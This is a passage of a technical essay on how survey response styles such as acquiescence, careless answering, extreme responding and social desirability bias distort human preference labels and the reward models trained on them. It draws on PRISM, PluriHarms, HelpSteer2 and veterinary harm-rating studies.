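| Original, Lucid | 1,400 | 14.7 points | +2.2 points |
| Repeat, Lucid/Cint | 2,193 | 11.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Repeat, Bovitz | 3,036 | 4.9 points | −0.3 points (not significant) |

The link between education and acquiescence reappeared on the original platform, Lucid/Cint, but not on the better one, Bovitz. Cruz and colleagues conclude that it came from inattentive and fraudulent respondents. Survey takers sometimes have a financial reason to claim a rare characteristic, such as a postgraduate degree. If the people who do this also tick "true" without much thought, highly educated people will seem to acquiesce most. Answers to a question about pets being eaten in Springfield, Ohio, are consistent with this explanation. On Lucid/Cint, the question's two wordings produced answers nearly 25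 points apart among people who said they had a postgraduate degree, and no such gap among anyone else. On Bovitz, wording made no significant difference at any level of education.

Cruz and colleagues also tested two more charitable explanations, neither of which fits their results. Educated people might defer to researchers on details they half remember, or they might dislike admitting they are unsure. But acquiescence was unrelated to political knowledge, and on Bovitz it had no positive link with education whether or not people could answer "not sure".

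Attention checks only partly screened out acquiescence. Respondents in both new surveys read a short passage and answered three questions about it. About 41% on Lucid/Cint got all three right, compared with 66% on Bovitz. Near the middle of the education scale, the published estimates imply acquiescence of about 17 points among Lucid/Cint respondents who got all three wrong and about 9 points among those who got all three right. Acquiescence still rose slightly with education in the group that got all three right.

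Carelessness probably accounts for much of the acquiescence on the cheaper platform. It is less likely to explain all acquiescence, since people on Bovitz who passed every check still show about 5 points of it. The two panels may also differ in ways unrelated to honesty or attention.

### Why yes-saying and not reading look alike

People who rate AI answers online for money are in much the same position as these survey takers. Some will read the material and lean towards yes when unsure, while others will tick yes without reading it because that is quick. Researchers can't tell these two groups apart by using opposite wordings alone.

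Suppose some raters don't read, while the rest read and answer correctly. The gap between the two wordings is then

gap = share who don't read × (2 × their chance of ticking yes − 1)

A 10-point gap can arise because 10% of raters don't read and always tick yes, because 20% don't read and tick yes three times in four, or because everyone reads but one in ten is unsure and falls back on yes. Raters who tick yes or no at random with equal probability produce no gap, so a small gap doesn't show that raters were paying attention.

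Two other useful checks are to ask the same question twice, some time apart, and to include cases so obvious that anyone who reads them will get them right. Half of these cases call for a yes and half for a no.

| Rater | Same question twice | Question and its reverse | Obvious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and judges | Same answer | Opposite answers | Right |
| Reads, says yes when unsure | Same answer | Yes to both when unsure | Right |
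| Doesn't read, always ticks yes | Same answer | Yes to both | Wrong half the time |
| Doesn't read, ticks at random | Different half the time | Same answer half the time | Wrong half the time |

Acquiescence and careless answering need different treatment. Raters who read the questions but tend to agree still give useful answers, and averaging over both wordings of a question will cancel out this tendency. Labels from raters who don't read the questions contain no information, so it is best to find and drop them.

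Like lenient raters, raters who tick yes without reading raise approval overall, but they also damage the reward by shrinking the difference between answers. If 80% of attentive raters approve of answer A and 40% approve of answer B, and a fifth of all raters tick yes without reading, approval becomes 84% for A and 52% for B. The difference shrinks from 40 points to 32. A forced choice between the answers removes the general rise, but non-readers who always click the same side still shrink the difference, as any position habit does. Some of the tilt towards second answers in HelpSteer2 could come from such clicking.

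### Is acquiescence a habit of the person?

In *The Great Response-Style Myth* (1965), Leonard Rorer argued that acquiescence has very little influence on personality questionnaire scores. If some people have a general tendency to agree, different measures of it should pick out the same people, but Rorer found that they mostly didn't. Apparent yes-saying can also be honest reporting, since a person who says yes to a long list of symptoms may have many of them.

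The opposite-wording experiments assigned people to a version at random, so real differences in belief can't explain the gap. But an average gap doesn't show that the same people acquiesce each time. The evidence that acquiescence is a lasting personal habit still comes from the stability research that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas reviewed.

Survey researchers have offered two explanations for acquiescence that don't depend on personality. People may defer to whoever is asking, or they may say yes when they don't know the answer. Rorer's critique does little to weaken either explanation. Hill and Roberts's results fit the second fairly well, because the gap varied so much between questions. It was close to zero for the claim that China created the coronavirus as a weapon, but 43 points when Chinese respondents judged whether Barack Obama was born abroad. Hill and Roberts suggest that the Chinese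 sample acquiesced more because many of the claims were about American politics and therefore unfamiliar.

If raters fall back on saying yes when they are unsure, a constant offset for each rater is too simple a description of the bias. Raters would say yes most often to the answers they find hardest to judge, such as long proofs or specialised medical advice. Subtracting each rater's average lean would correct too much on easy answers and too little on hard ones. A reward model could learn to favour answers that are difficult to check, even if every rater shared the same habit.

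### Yes-saying in preference data

There seems to be no public set of human safety or quality labels in which raters answered the same yes/no question worded in both directions. One may still exist, since a dataset could contain a few reversed questions without anyone mentioning them, but nobody appears to have published an estimate of acquiescence among people who rate AI answers. The study with the closest title, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), tests language models instead of human raters. Raters' preference for answers that agree with the user is a separate matter, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that it differs between datasets.

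*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) comes close to allowing a test for acquiescence. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Before talking to any models, they used a slider to show how much they agreed with statements such as "It is important for an AI to be factual." Average agreement was between 86 and 89 out of 100 for qualities like factuality and fluency. Acquiescence could have raised these figures, but the survey had no reversed statements, so we can't tell by how much. It clearly didn't make everyone agree with everything, because average agreement that an AI should reflect the participant's own values was only 54.

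Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that acquiescence may also affect people who choose the written principles for training an AI. Someone may agree with two principles that contradict each other. Ghafouri et al. propose checking for this with pairs of equivalent statements, such as that an AI should be honest and that it should not deceive users, but they have not run this test. Someone who tends to agree with any statement would agree with both of these and so pass the test.

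### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues did test whether raters are consistent. They argue more broadly that the field assumes people have preferences about AI answers and works on how to combine them, when some ratings may reflect no preference at all. They borrow the term "non-attitude" from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. They distinguish non-attitudes from preferences people construct on the spot, failures of the rating task, and genuine preferences.

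Ghafouri and colleagues first looked in PRISM, a dataset in which people talked with language models and rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to the raters. The researchers searched for pairs of ratings that one person gave to very similar material, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. They report that 136 of the 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent.

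In the best-known example, a participant typed "Hello", the model offered its help, and the participant scored this same exchange 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave scores of 89 and then 15 to an accurate explanation of whether one may bury a geocache. In a third case, the model merely repeated the user's words, and the rater scored this failure once at 1 and once at 47.

The totals behind these examples are hard to interpret. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and 44 of those came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, people gave different scores to different answers, which is not a sign of inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many identical answers received similar scores, so readers can't calculate a rate of inconsistent scoring from the 44 cases.

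The denominator of 683 pairs is also uncertain. An appendix lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of which differ by at least 15 points, but doesn't explain how they relate to the 683. The mean difference of 23.7 points, listed beside the 683, fits the larger pool better. If only 136 of the 683 pairs differed by 15 points or more, those 136 would have to differ by about 60 points on average to produce that mean. The 44 pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues examined closely differed by an average of only 35.

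The larger pool may not consist of repeated ratings. PRISM participants rated up to four answers together in the first turn of a conversation and two in every later turn. Kirk and colleagues' totals imply roughly 61,000 pairs of answers that one person rated together, and Ghafouri and colleagues' loosest threshold yields 60,557 pairs. The match could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, most of the rating differences within these pairs are ordinary preferences for one answer over another, which PRISM set out to collect.

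Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats from separate occasions. In later turns, PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side, and for a prompt like "Hello" these could easily be identical. A person might still move the two sliders apart because they assume the scores should differ. This can't explain all three scores for the greeting, since each of these screens showed only two answers.

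Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement failures and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. Their coding rules treated generic content as a reason to choose that label, so this result is less informative than it looks. They acknowledge that the classification involved judgement and that they could not observe what raters were thinking.

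Ghafouri and colleagues argue against carelessness as an explanation because the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and do well on clear cases. Given the Lucid results, passing attention checks is weak evidence that a rater was careful. Doing well on clear cases is stronger evidence, though a rater can read those and skim the rest. Whatever their cause, the inconsistencies are not evidence of acquiescence, because someone who approves of everything would have given the greeting the same high score three times.

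### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

The second dataset shows more clearly whether raters were paying attention. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had Prolific participants rate 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible), assuming that an AI gave a helpful and accurate answer. They dropped 8 of 108 participants for failing attention checks. The remaining 100 rated three plainly harmful prompts 92.0 on average and three plainly benign ones 6.6. If careless ratings average 50, at most 13% of the ratings on the benign prompts were careless, because a larger share would have pulled the average above 6.6.

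Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in this data, which gave 673 pairs of ratings. In 240 of those rating pairs (36%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that only three of the seven prompt pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful than the other. Raters should have scored the prompts in those four pairs differently, so the 36% combines inconsistent ratings with justified differences.

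On the three equivalent pairs, 71% of raters gave the two prompts scores within 15 points of each other, and 17% gave them scores more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request worded differently. The average scores for these two prompts were 79.6 and 64.7. Random clicking would not move the average in one direction, so raters were probably responding to the wording. They may have been right to do so, because one prompt was about rapidly increasing reactivity and the other was about maximising power output, which sounds more like normal operation.

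Five percent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart to a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, though both questions averaged 6.2. There is little to disagree about in these questions, so 5% is a rough estimate of how often carelessness alone produces such a difference. The rate was 24% for the reactor pair and 22% for a pair about security research, so most of the instability on those prompts seems to come from raters who were reading but had no settled view, or who saw a difference between the prompts.

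Across the four pairs that should have differed, raters scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 8% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a much more graphic version. Carelessness is the most natural explanation, although the rater may have confused the direction of the scale.

### How much does filtering change?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points, but their appendix supports smaller figures.

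To get the majority verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters and checked whether most scored a prompt above 50. They did this with all raters, with the more consistent half, and with the less consistent half. Compared with using everyone, filtering out the less consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and filtering out the more consistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150.

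The 13.2 points are the difference between the average ratings of the two halves. Dropping one half moves the overall average by half as much, about 6.6 points.

An 11% change would still matter, but some of it is probably chance. Li and colleagues deliberately filled PluriHarms with borderline prompts, where replacing a few raters can easily change the result of a five-person vote. Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many verdicts change after dropping half the raters at random, so there is no baseline for the 17 changed verdicts.

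### Are inconsistent raters more permissive?

Raters with more inconsistent scores tended to give lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65 across raters. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness instead of just adding noise.

One might suspect simple arithmetic. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary, and so will look both strict and consistent. The measure they used largely avoids this problem. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

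inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in random groups of the same rater's scores

When a rater scores everything near 100, the variances in the ratio's numerator and denominator are both small, so the ratio isn't automatically low. It comes out at about 1, which indicates slightly less consistency than the average rater shows in this data.

The ends of the scale could still matter if they affect some themes more than others. A strict rater may give 100 to every prompt about child harm but spread their scores on workplace conduct. The ratio then falls for the first theme and rises for the second, and the effect on the average depends on the mix of themes. The appendices rule out the simplest version of the objection but contain no test of this one.

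A more basic problem with calling this ratio inconsistency is that the prompts within a theme are supposed to differ. Li and colleagues generated them to range from benign to plainly harmful, so a careful rater should give them very different scores.

| | Weapons: benign, borderline, harmful | Workplace: benign, borderline, harmful | Average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each request | 10, 50, 90 | 10, 50, 90 | 50 | about 1 |
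| Goes mostly by topic | 90, 95, 100 | 50, 55, 60 | 75 | about 0.04 |

By this measure, the first rater's scores are no more orderly than random ones, while the second rater's look highly consistent. The first rater is also more permissive on average, because they recognise when a request about an alarming topic is benign. If PluriHarms contains both kinds of rater, it would show a negative correlation even if every rater was careful and had firm views.

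Ghafouri and colleagues' own statistical model gives some support to this reading. About half of the variation in the ratio was between themes, and only about 11% was between raters. A theme with more varied prompts would produce a higher ratio for every rater. None of the demographic or psychological traits they tried predicted a rater's ratio well.

A developer who filtered raters by this ratio might therefore remove people who read each request closely and keep those who react to its topic. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Existing PluriHarms data would allow a better test, because every prompt comes with the level of harm that Li and colleagues aimed for when generating it. A careful but permissive rater's scores should follow those levels closely, while a careless rater's should be nearly unrelated to them.

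## Extreme and middle responding in ratings and strength labels

Careful raters who broadly agree about quality may still use a rating scale very differently. Zhao and colleagues had 15 experts score Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as brushwork and composition. The share of scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across experts, and their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65.

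The experts were judging art rather than language-model answers, and some of the spread may come from the paintings, because each of the three five-person panels scored a different genre. But each expert gave 250 scores, so chance explains little of the spread. Zhao and colleagues also tried to align the experts' scales by showing them reference paintings for the levels of the scale before scoring, which the experts could reopen at any time. If ratings still vary this much with shared examples, written guidelines probably won't remove the variation either.

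In extreme responding, a rater favors the ends of the scale and so moves the average more than a cautious rater does. Suppose two cautious raters give answer A a 3 and answer B a 4, while an extreme rater gives A a 5 and B a 1. The averages are 3.67 for A and 3.00 for B, so A comes out ahead although two of the three raters preferred B. A regression reward model trained on these averages learns the extreme rater's ranking. That ranking may be right if the rater noticed a serious fault in B, but it is a mistake if the rater gives 1s and 5s to everything, and one pair of scores isn't enough to tell which is the case.

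### Different thresholds on a harm scale

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, found similar differences in judgements of language-model output. They split passages from six models' answers to veterinary questions into 4,068 claims. Fifteen vets, veterinary students and recent graduates scored how much harm each claim could do if it was wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). Three people scored each claim, following guidelines with worked examples for every level. Their agreement was 0.467 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

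To find out why agreement was low, Kartáč and colleagues fitted a model in which each claim has a hidden harm level, θ, and each rater has four thresholds, τ, one between each pair of neighbouring scores:

P(rater gives k) / P(rater gives k − 1) = e^(θ − τ_k)

When a claim's harm level equals the threshold between 3 and 4, the rater is equally likely to give either score. The average of a rater's thresholds describes severity or leniency, and the distance between them describes how much the rater favors extreme or middle scores. Suppose one rater has thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3, and another has thresholds at −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Both sets average zero, so neither rater is harsher overall. But for a claim with a harm level of 2, the first rater gives a 5 about 21% of the time and the second about 77% of the time.

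The real raters had similar overall sensitivity to harm but substantially different thresholds. Their scores varied about as much as the model predicts for consistent raters, so Kartáč and colleagues concluded that most of the differences were systematic. This is good evidence that careful experts can use the same five numbers differently, but weaker evidence of a response style, because everyone was rating the same kind of material. Someone who gives many 5s may favor the end of the scale, or may think that most wrong claims about drugs endanger animals.

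As a group, the raters chose 2, 3 and 4 much more often than 1 or 5. This could be middle responding, or most of the claims could have been moderately risky. The stronger language models most often gave the same claims a 4, while the human scores centred on 3, so the claims alone can't explain both patterns.

### How a strength label brings the scale back

Forced choice prevents extreme and middle responding, but both can return when raters must also say how much better the chosen answer is, because they answer that question on a scale.

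For HelpSteer2-Preference, which NVIDIA released in 2024, Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair of responses. Raters had seven options. They could call either response slightly better, better or much better, coded from −3 to 3 with no zero, or say that neither was valid.

Leaving out a tie option keeps raters from choosing the exact middle of the scale, which matters because people differ in how readily they call a tie. When experts compared paintings in a study by Zhao and colleagues, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7% across experts, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. However, a rater who avoids commitment can still answer "slightly better" every time, which makes the two slight preferences the new middle of the scale.

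Wang and colleagues tried to tie each strength label to the content of the answers. They told raters to choose "much better" if one answer was correct and the other wasn't, and "slightly better" only if the two were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well. This should limit extreme responding on questions of fact. The guidance on style was looser. A minor difference in clarity or formatting called for "slightly better", a clear one for "better" and a major one for "much better", but raters had to decide for themselves what counted as major.

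The strength labels followed the helpfulness scores that the same raters gave. Of the slight preferences, 58.0% went with a one-point difference in helpfulness, while 93.4% of strong preferences went with a difference of three or four points. This doesn't rule out extreme responding, since a rater who favors the ends of one scale will probably favor the ends of the other in the same sitting.

Averaging each pair's three most similar labels, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces the effect of one rater's response style. If two raters say "slightly better" (1) and one says "much better" (3), the mean is 1.67, which rounds to a final label of 2. If a fourth rater also says "slightly better", the three most similar labels are all 1, and the extreme label has no effect.

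The same procedure removes every pair on which raters chose different winners, which accounts for much of the rise in agreement from 0.489 to 0.878. The three labels could be at most two points apart, so a pair with different winners could pass only if all its labels were −1 or 1. Those labels average −0.33 or 0.33, which rounds to zero, and the pair is then removed.

Even random labels would show high agreement after this filtering. If three raters chose at random among the six strengths, a quarter of the pairs would pass the filter. Agreement on those pairs, by the same kind of measure, would be 0.77 if the step from −1 to 1 counts as one point, or 0.86 if it counts as two. The real raters did much better than chance, but the raw figure of 0.489, from before filtering, is the measure of their agreement.

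Filtering still seems to have helped the reward model. In a later test, the model scored 93.7 on RewardBench with the full procedure and 92.7 without the limit on disagreement. It scored 92.3 when Wang and colleagues removed the limit and also averaged all the labels instead of the closest three.

Most of HelpSteer2's 5.1-point tilt towards the second response comes from the weakest preference labels. Raters called the second response slightly better in 18.5% of pairs and the first slightly better in 14.8%, a gap of 3.7 points. A habit of favouring the second position would produce such a gap, because it most easily changes choices between nearly equal answers, but so would a small advantage in quality. In either case, a loss that gives less weight to slight preferences will reduce the effect of the tilt.

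### Margin and scaled losses

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores strength. Write Δr for the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one, and m for the strength label, from 1 to 3. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of including m:

margin loss = −log σ(Δr − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(Δr)

The margin loss comes from Meta's Llama 2 and trains the reward model to score the chosen answer further above the rejected one when the label is stronger. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, multiplies the ordinary loss by the label, so a "much better" pair counts as if it appeared three times in the data.

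Suppose two raters see the same difference between two answers, but one always says "much better" and the other always says "slightly better". The table gives the slope of each loss, which measures how strongly one label pushes the two answers' rewards apart.

| Current lead of the chosen answer | Margin loss, slightly better | Margin loss, much better | Scaled loss, slightly better | Scaled loss, much better |
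|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 2.19 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

In the scaled loss, the rater who says "much better" always counts three times as much as the other rater. In the margin loss, the two raters count almost equally when the reward model ranks the two answers in the wrong order, and the difference grows as the model scores the chosen answer further above the rejected one.

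The scaled loss and the margin loss therefore treat disagreement differently. Suppose one rater says A is much better, two say B is slightly better, and the developer trains on all three labels. The ordinary loss is smallest when B leads by 0.69. The scaled loss in effect counts three votes for A and two for B, so it is smallest when A leads by 0.41, and the one extreme rater outweighs the other two. The margin loss is smallest when B leads by about 1.03, because its slope never exceeds 1 and so no label can count as more than one full vote.

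Extreme responding gives a rater more weight under the scaled loss, but under the margin loss it widens the gaps between rewards. Suppose seven in ten raters choose A, and everyone uses the same strength label whichever answer they choose. The ordinary and scaled losses both put A ahead by 0.85, whatever the label. The margin loss puts A ahead by 1.43 if everyone says "slightly better" and by 3.29 if everyone says "much better".

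If all raters had the same habit, neither effect would do much harm, since the rewards would mostly keep their order. The risk is greater when different groups rate different prompts. If Scale AI's raters gave stronger preference ratings than Translated's in HelpSteer3 out of habit rather than because of the prompts, a scaled loss would give Scale AI's prompts more influence over what the reward model learns.

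Wang and colleagues expect the scaled loss to be more robust to errors, because raters make more mistakes on slight preferences than on strong ones. This is plausible when the strength label depends mainly on the answers. But if a rater says "much better" about nearly everything, the loss also triples the weight of that rater's mistakes.

The RewardBench results favour the scaled loss. Each pairwise model had two versions, one trained from an ordinary language model and the other from a regression reward model already trained on the helpfulness scores.

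| Reward model | From an ordinary language model | From the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin loss | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The strength labels seem to contain useful information, since the scaled loss closed most of the gap between plain Bradley–Terry and regression. But the differences are small, and Wang and colleagues picked the version of each model that scored highest on the benchmark used to compare them. They also trained language models using the three pairwise losses in DPO. These models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, and the differences are well within the margin of error. None of these experiments varied the raters' habits, so they can't show how much harm extreme responding does.

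### What newer work does with strength

A more recent comparison is less clear about which loss is best. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller language models as reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The scaled loss did better than the margin loss in five of six cases on RewardBench, but the margin loss did better in four of six on RM-Bench, another test of reward models.

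Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose the numbers in these losses by hand, with no model of how people pick a label. They instead learn thresholds from the data. If one response's reward is slightly higher than the other's, the most likely label is "slightly better", and if the gap exceeds the highest threshold, it is "much better". They describe this method as consistently matching or beating the others, though its best version came first in only seven of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark.

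Learned thresholds can correct for a habit that all raters share. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted some or all of the labels by one level, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. But their method uses the same thresholds for everyone. Correcting for differences between raters would require separate thresholds for each person, as in the veterinary study.

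Other projects still fix the numbers in advance. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the label as the default margin, which assumes that the step from "slightly better" to "better" equals the step from "better" to "much better". *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a much steeper scale from INF-ORM, a 2024 reward model, with values of 1, 3 and 10. The paper's own version multiplies the loss by these values, so one "much better" label outweighs nine "slightly better" labels for the other answer. INF-ORM's labels came from GPT-4o instead of people. Using a single judge avoids differences between raters, but any bias in how that judge uses the scale affects the whole dataset.

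Another approach compares strengths only within one rater's labels. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each rater's comparisons from strongest to weakest and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. If one rater labels three pairs 3, 2 and 1 and another labels the same pairs 30, 20 and 10, both produce the same ranking. A rater who says "much better" every time produces no ranking, so only their choice of winner in each pair is useful.

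Kaufmann and colleagues tested the idea on simulated choices, using response time as the sign of preference strength, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. They gave each simulated group of comparisons its own speed, much as real raters differ in speed. Their method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. Applying it to real raters' strength labels requires knowing who gave each label, which public datasets rarely record.

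Preference strength can also be measured with a forced choice. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) has a judge pick the stronger of two preferences, and uses GPT-4.1 as the judge in one experiment. If a human did this, a positive rater slope would multiply both differences by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. This method requires more reading, because each judgement involves four answers and up to two prompts.

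In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) estimate preference strength with a model instead of asking raters for it. They train an initial reward model on plain choices, measure the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and train a new reward model on the pairs with the largest gaps. To check that the gaps are meaningful, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. It gave the same verdict all twelve times for over half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, and for under 40% in the fifth with the smallest. Raters' habits in using scales can't affect these gaps, because the initial model learns only from which response won each pair. The initial model's mistakes can still affect the new one, since a pair it wrongly scores as nearly equal may be dropped from the training data.

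## Social desirability, and the liking for answers that agree

A reward model trained only on which answer raters chose learns nothing about how they use a scale, but it does learn from whatever made them choose that answer. Some raters choose an answer because it looks like the one a decent person would choose, and some because it agrees with what the user said. Both reasons can favor one answer over the other, so they don't cancel in a comparison the way a constant added to every score would.

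### How surveys detect social desirability

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why people shift their answers towards what others would approve of. They may fear a material consequence, such as losing a benefit, or worry what others will think. They may also want to protect their self-image, which can happen even when nobody else will see the answer.

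The best evidence comes from studies that checked people's answers against records. In a study of Ugandan businesses, 85% of those that had evaded tax denied it. Across the studies that Bursztyn and colleagues reviewed, people who had done something disapproved of often denied it, while people who hadn't done it rarely said they had. For approved behaviour such as voting, people who hadn't done it often said they had, while people who had done it rarely denied it. Random mistakes would not favour the socially approved answer in both cases.

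Researchers have no record of what people privately think, so they need indirect ways to detect answers shaded to look good. One is a desirability scale, such as the Marlowe–Crowne scale of 1960, which treats the wish to look good as a lasting trait. Researchers expect people who claim many rare virtues on such a scale to shade their other answers too, though someone who really is that virtuous also gets a high score. The scales are more informative when combined with an experiment. In one study of sexual media use, a forgiving introduction to the question made no difference overall, but people with high desirability scores reported more use after reading it.

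Researchers can also vary how private the answers are. In a Norwegian experiment during the 2019 local elections, 4.2% of people interviewed by phone said they had voted when they had not, compared with 2.8% of those who answered online. In both groups, 0.3% said they had not voted when they had. Privacy reduces the fear of other people's judgement but not the wish to protect one's self-image, and emphasising anonymity too much can make a question seem more sensitive.

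A list experiment hides each person's answer inside a total. Half the respondents see a few harmless statements, such as "I own a pet", and report how many are true of them. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.3, the sensitive statement must be true of about 50% of people, though nobody can tell which ones. This works only if respondents count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the others.

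Direct questions were more accurate than list experiments in the only two studies Bursztyn and colleagues know of that checked list experiments against individual records. List experiments usually produce higher estimates of sensitive behaviour, and researchers often assume the higher estimates are more accurate. In the Ugandan tax study, however, false positives rose from 5% with a direct question to about 18% with the list, apparently because respondents found the task confusing. In a study of voting, some people seem to have given a plausible number without working through the list.

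### Under-reported conspiracy beliefs in seven countries

In *The impact of social desirability bias on conspiracy belief measurement across cultures*, Smallpage, Enders and colleagues (2022) used a similar design. In March 2016, 8,290 people in Great Britain, Germany, Sweden, Portugal, Italy, Poland and Argentina saw eight conspiratorial statements, or seven in Germany, where asking about Holocaust denial is illegal. Half the respondents ticked the statements they thought were true, and the other half reported only how many they thought were true.

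In every country, people who only gave the number of statements they believed reported more beliefs than people who ticked each statement. The difference averaged 0.78 beliefs, or about half a standard deviation, and ranged from 0.61 in Sweden to 1.00 in Poland. Adding up the average support for each statement gives roughly 1.5 ticks per person, so people who ticked statements reported about two thirds as many beliefs as those who gave only a number.

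The direction fits social desirability, but the size is uncertain because the list had no harmless statements, as a standard list experiment would. Someone who answered "3" still admitted to three conspiracy beliefs, so people may have held back even when counting, which would make the true bias larger than 0.78.

Careless answering could have exaggerated the difference instead. A respondent who picks a number from 0 to 8 at random gives 4 on average, about 2.5 more than the ticking group's average. If one in ten respondents did this, it would account for a third of the difference, and about three in ten would account for all of it. Hurried people in the ticking group may also have left beliefs they held unticked. Running both formats on eight dull statements would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

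Smallpage and colleagues can't tell which beliefs people hid. Support ranged from 3% for Holocaust denial to 53% for the claim that a few people will always run the country anyway, which is not very embarrassing to admit.

Acquiescence pushes reports of such beliefs the other way, as Hill and Roberts found by reversing their questions. The two errors can therefore offset each other and produce a believable figure, and correcting only one would make that figure less accurate.

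Reversing the wording of a question reverses the error from acquiescence but not the error from social desirability. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful, acquiescence adds 5 points to the share of yes answers, and a wish to look responsible adds 4 points to the share of answers that raters call harmful. The question "Is this answer harmful?" then gives 10 + 5 + 4 = 19% harmful. The question "Is this answer safe?" gives 90 + 5 − 4 = 91% safe, or 9% harmful. Averaging the two estimates of harm gives 14%, which removes the error from acquiescence but keeps the 4 points from social desirability.

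### Where it could enter preference data

All three motives for misreporting could affect people who rate AI answers. Raters are paid, and may expect to lose future work if their judgements are unusual. They may doubt that they are anonymous, sometimes with reason, since researchers showed in 2013 that worker IDs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk could reveal workers' identities. Even raters who trust the platform may not admit to enjoying a cruel joke, because they don't want to see themselves as people who would.

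Harm ratings are an obvious place to look for social desirability bias, because giving a borderline request a high harm score looks responsible and giving it a low one may look careless. A rater who doesn't want to seem prudish could feel the opposite pressure. Raters may also be reluctant to label something hate speech because the label can be uncomfortable to give, and *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) examines whether AI annotators show this kind of reluctance.

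Social desirability probably also affects how raters judge refusals. Suppose a rater privately prefers a crude joke to a polite refusal by 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Based on that preference alone, the rater would pick the refusal 38% of the time. If looking proper adds 0.8 to the refusal's score, the refusal leads by 0.3 and the rater picks it 57% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices learns to score the refusal higher, and the language model trained with it then refuses users who would privately have preferred the joke.

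Whether this counts as a bias depends on what the developer wanted to know. A rater who picks the refusal has answered correctly if the developer asked which answer is more appropriate, even if the rater found the other answer funnier, but has misreported their preference if the developer asked which answer they would rather receive. Many developers ask only which answer is "better", and then nobody can say how much of the 57% is error.

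The consistency checks proposed for preference data would miss most social desirability bias. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing whether raters give the same judgement on different occasions, under different wordings, in different orders and across related items. A rater who always picks the respectable answer would pass all four tests. They also list predicting actual behaviour as a sign of a genuine preference, and that test could catch a rater who praises refusals when rating but stops using a chatbot that refuses.

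Researchers could in principle run a list experiment on raters. Half the raters would see four ordinary pairs of answers and report only how many times they preferred the first answer. The other half would see the same four pairs plus the joke and the refusal, with the joke listed first. With 500 raters in each half and evenly split opinions, the standard error on the share who prefer the joke would be about 6.7 percentage points. Asking all 1,000 raters directly would give a standard error of 1.6 points. The list experiment would need about 18 times as many raters to match that precision, so researchers could use it to audit a few sensitive pairs but not to supply training labels.

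### What people say matters and what they reward

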